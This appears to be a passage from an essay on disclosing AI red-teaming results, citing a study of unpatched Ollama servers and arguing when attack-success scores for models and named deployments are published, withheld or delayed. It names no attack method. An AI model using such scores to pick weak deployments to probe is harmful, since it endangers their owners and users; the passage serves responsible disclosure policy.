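Experience with software flaws suggests that publishing a weakness doesn't make owners fix it. Xu and colleagues looked at Ollama servers running versions affected by five published flaws. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the vulnerable addresses later upgraded. Most of the improvement came from old addresses disappearing and new ones appearing with different versions. Some owners may have upgraded while moving to a new address, and people who leave a server open to the internet are probably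 less careful than most. Still, a developer shouldn't expect customers to abandon an old model just because it scored badly.

Publishing scores is easiest to justify for models and standard products, which attackers can test privately anyway. It is much harder to justify for a named company's own deployment, because without a public score an attacker would have to probe the deployment and risk detection. Testers should instead give these results to the deployment's owner and to any insurers or regulators who need them.

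Published scores should state the number of attempts, the safeguards in use and the type of task, because a single average can mislead buyers. Testers can withhold the text of successful attacks without making the scores less useful to buyers. If a widely used model does very badly, its developer should have a short period to warn customers and move them to a better version before the score appears.
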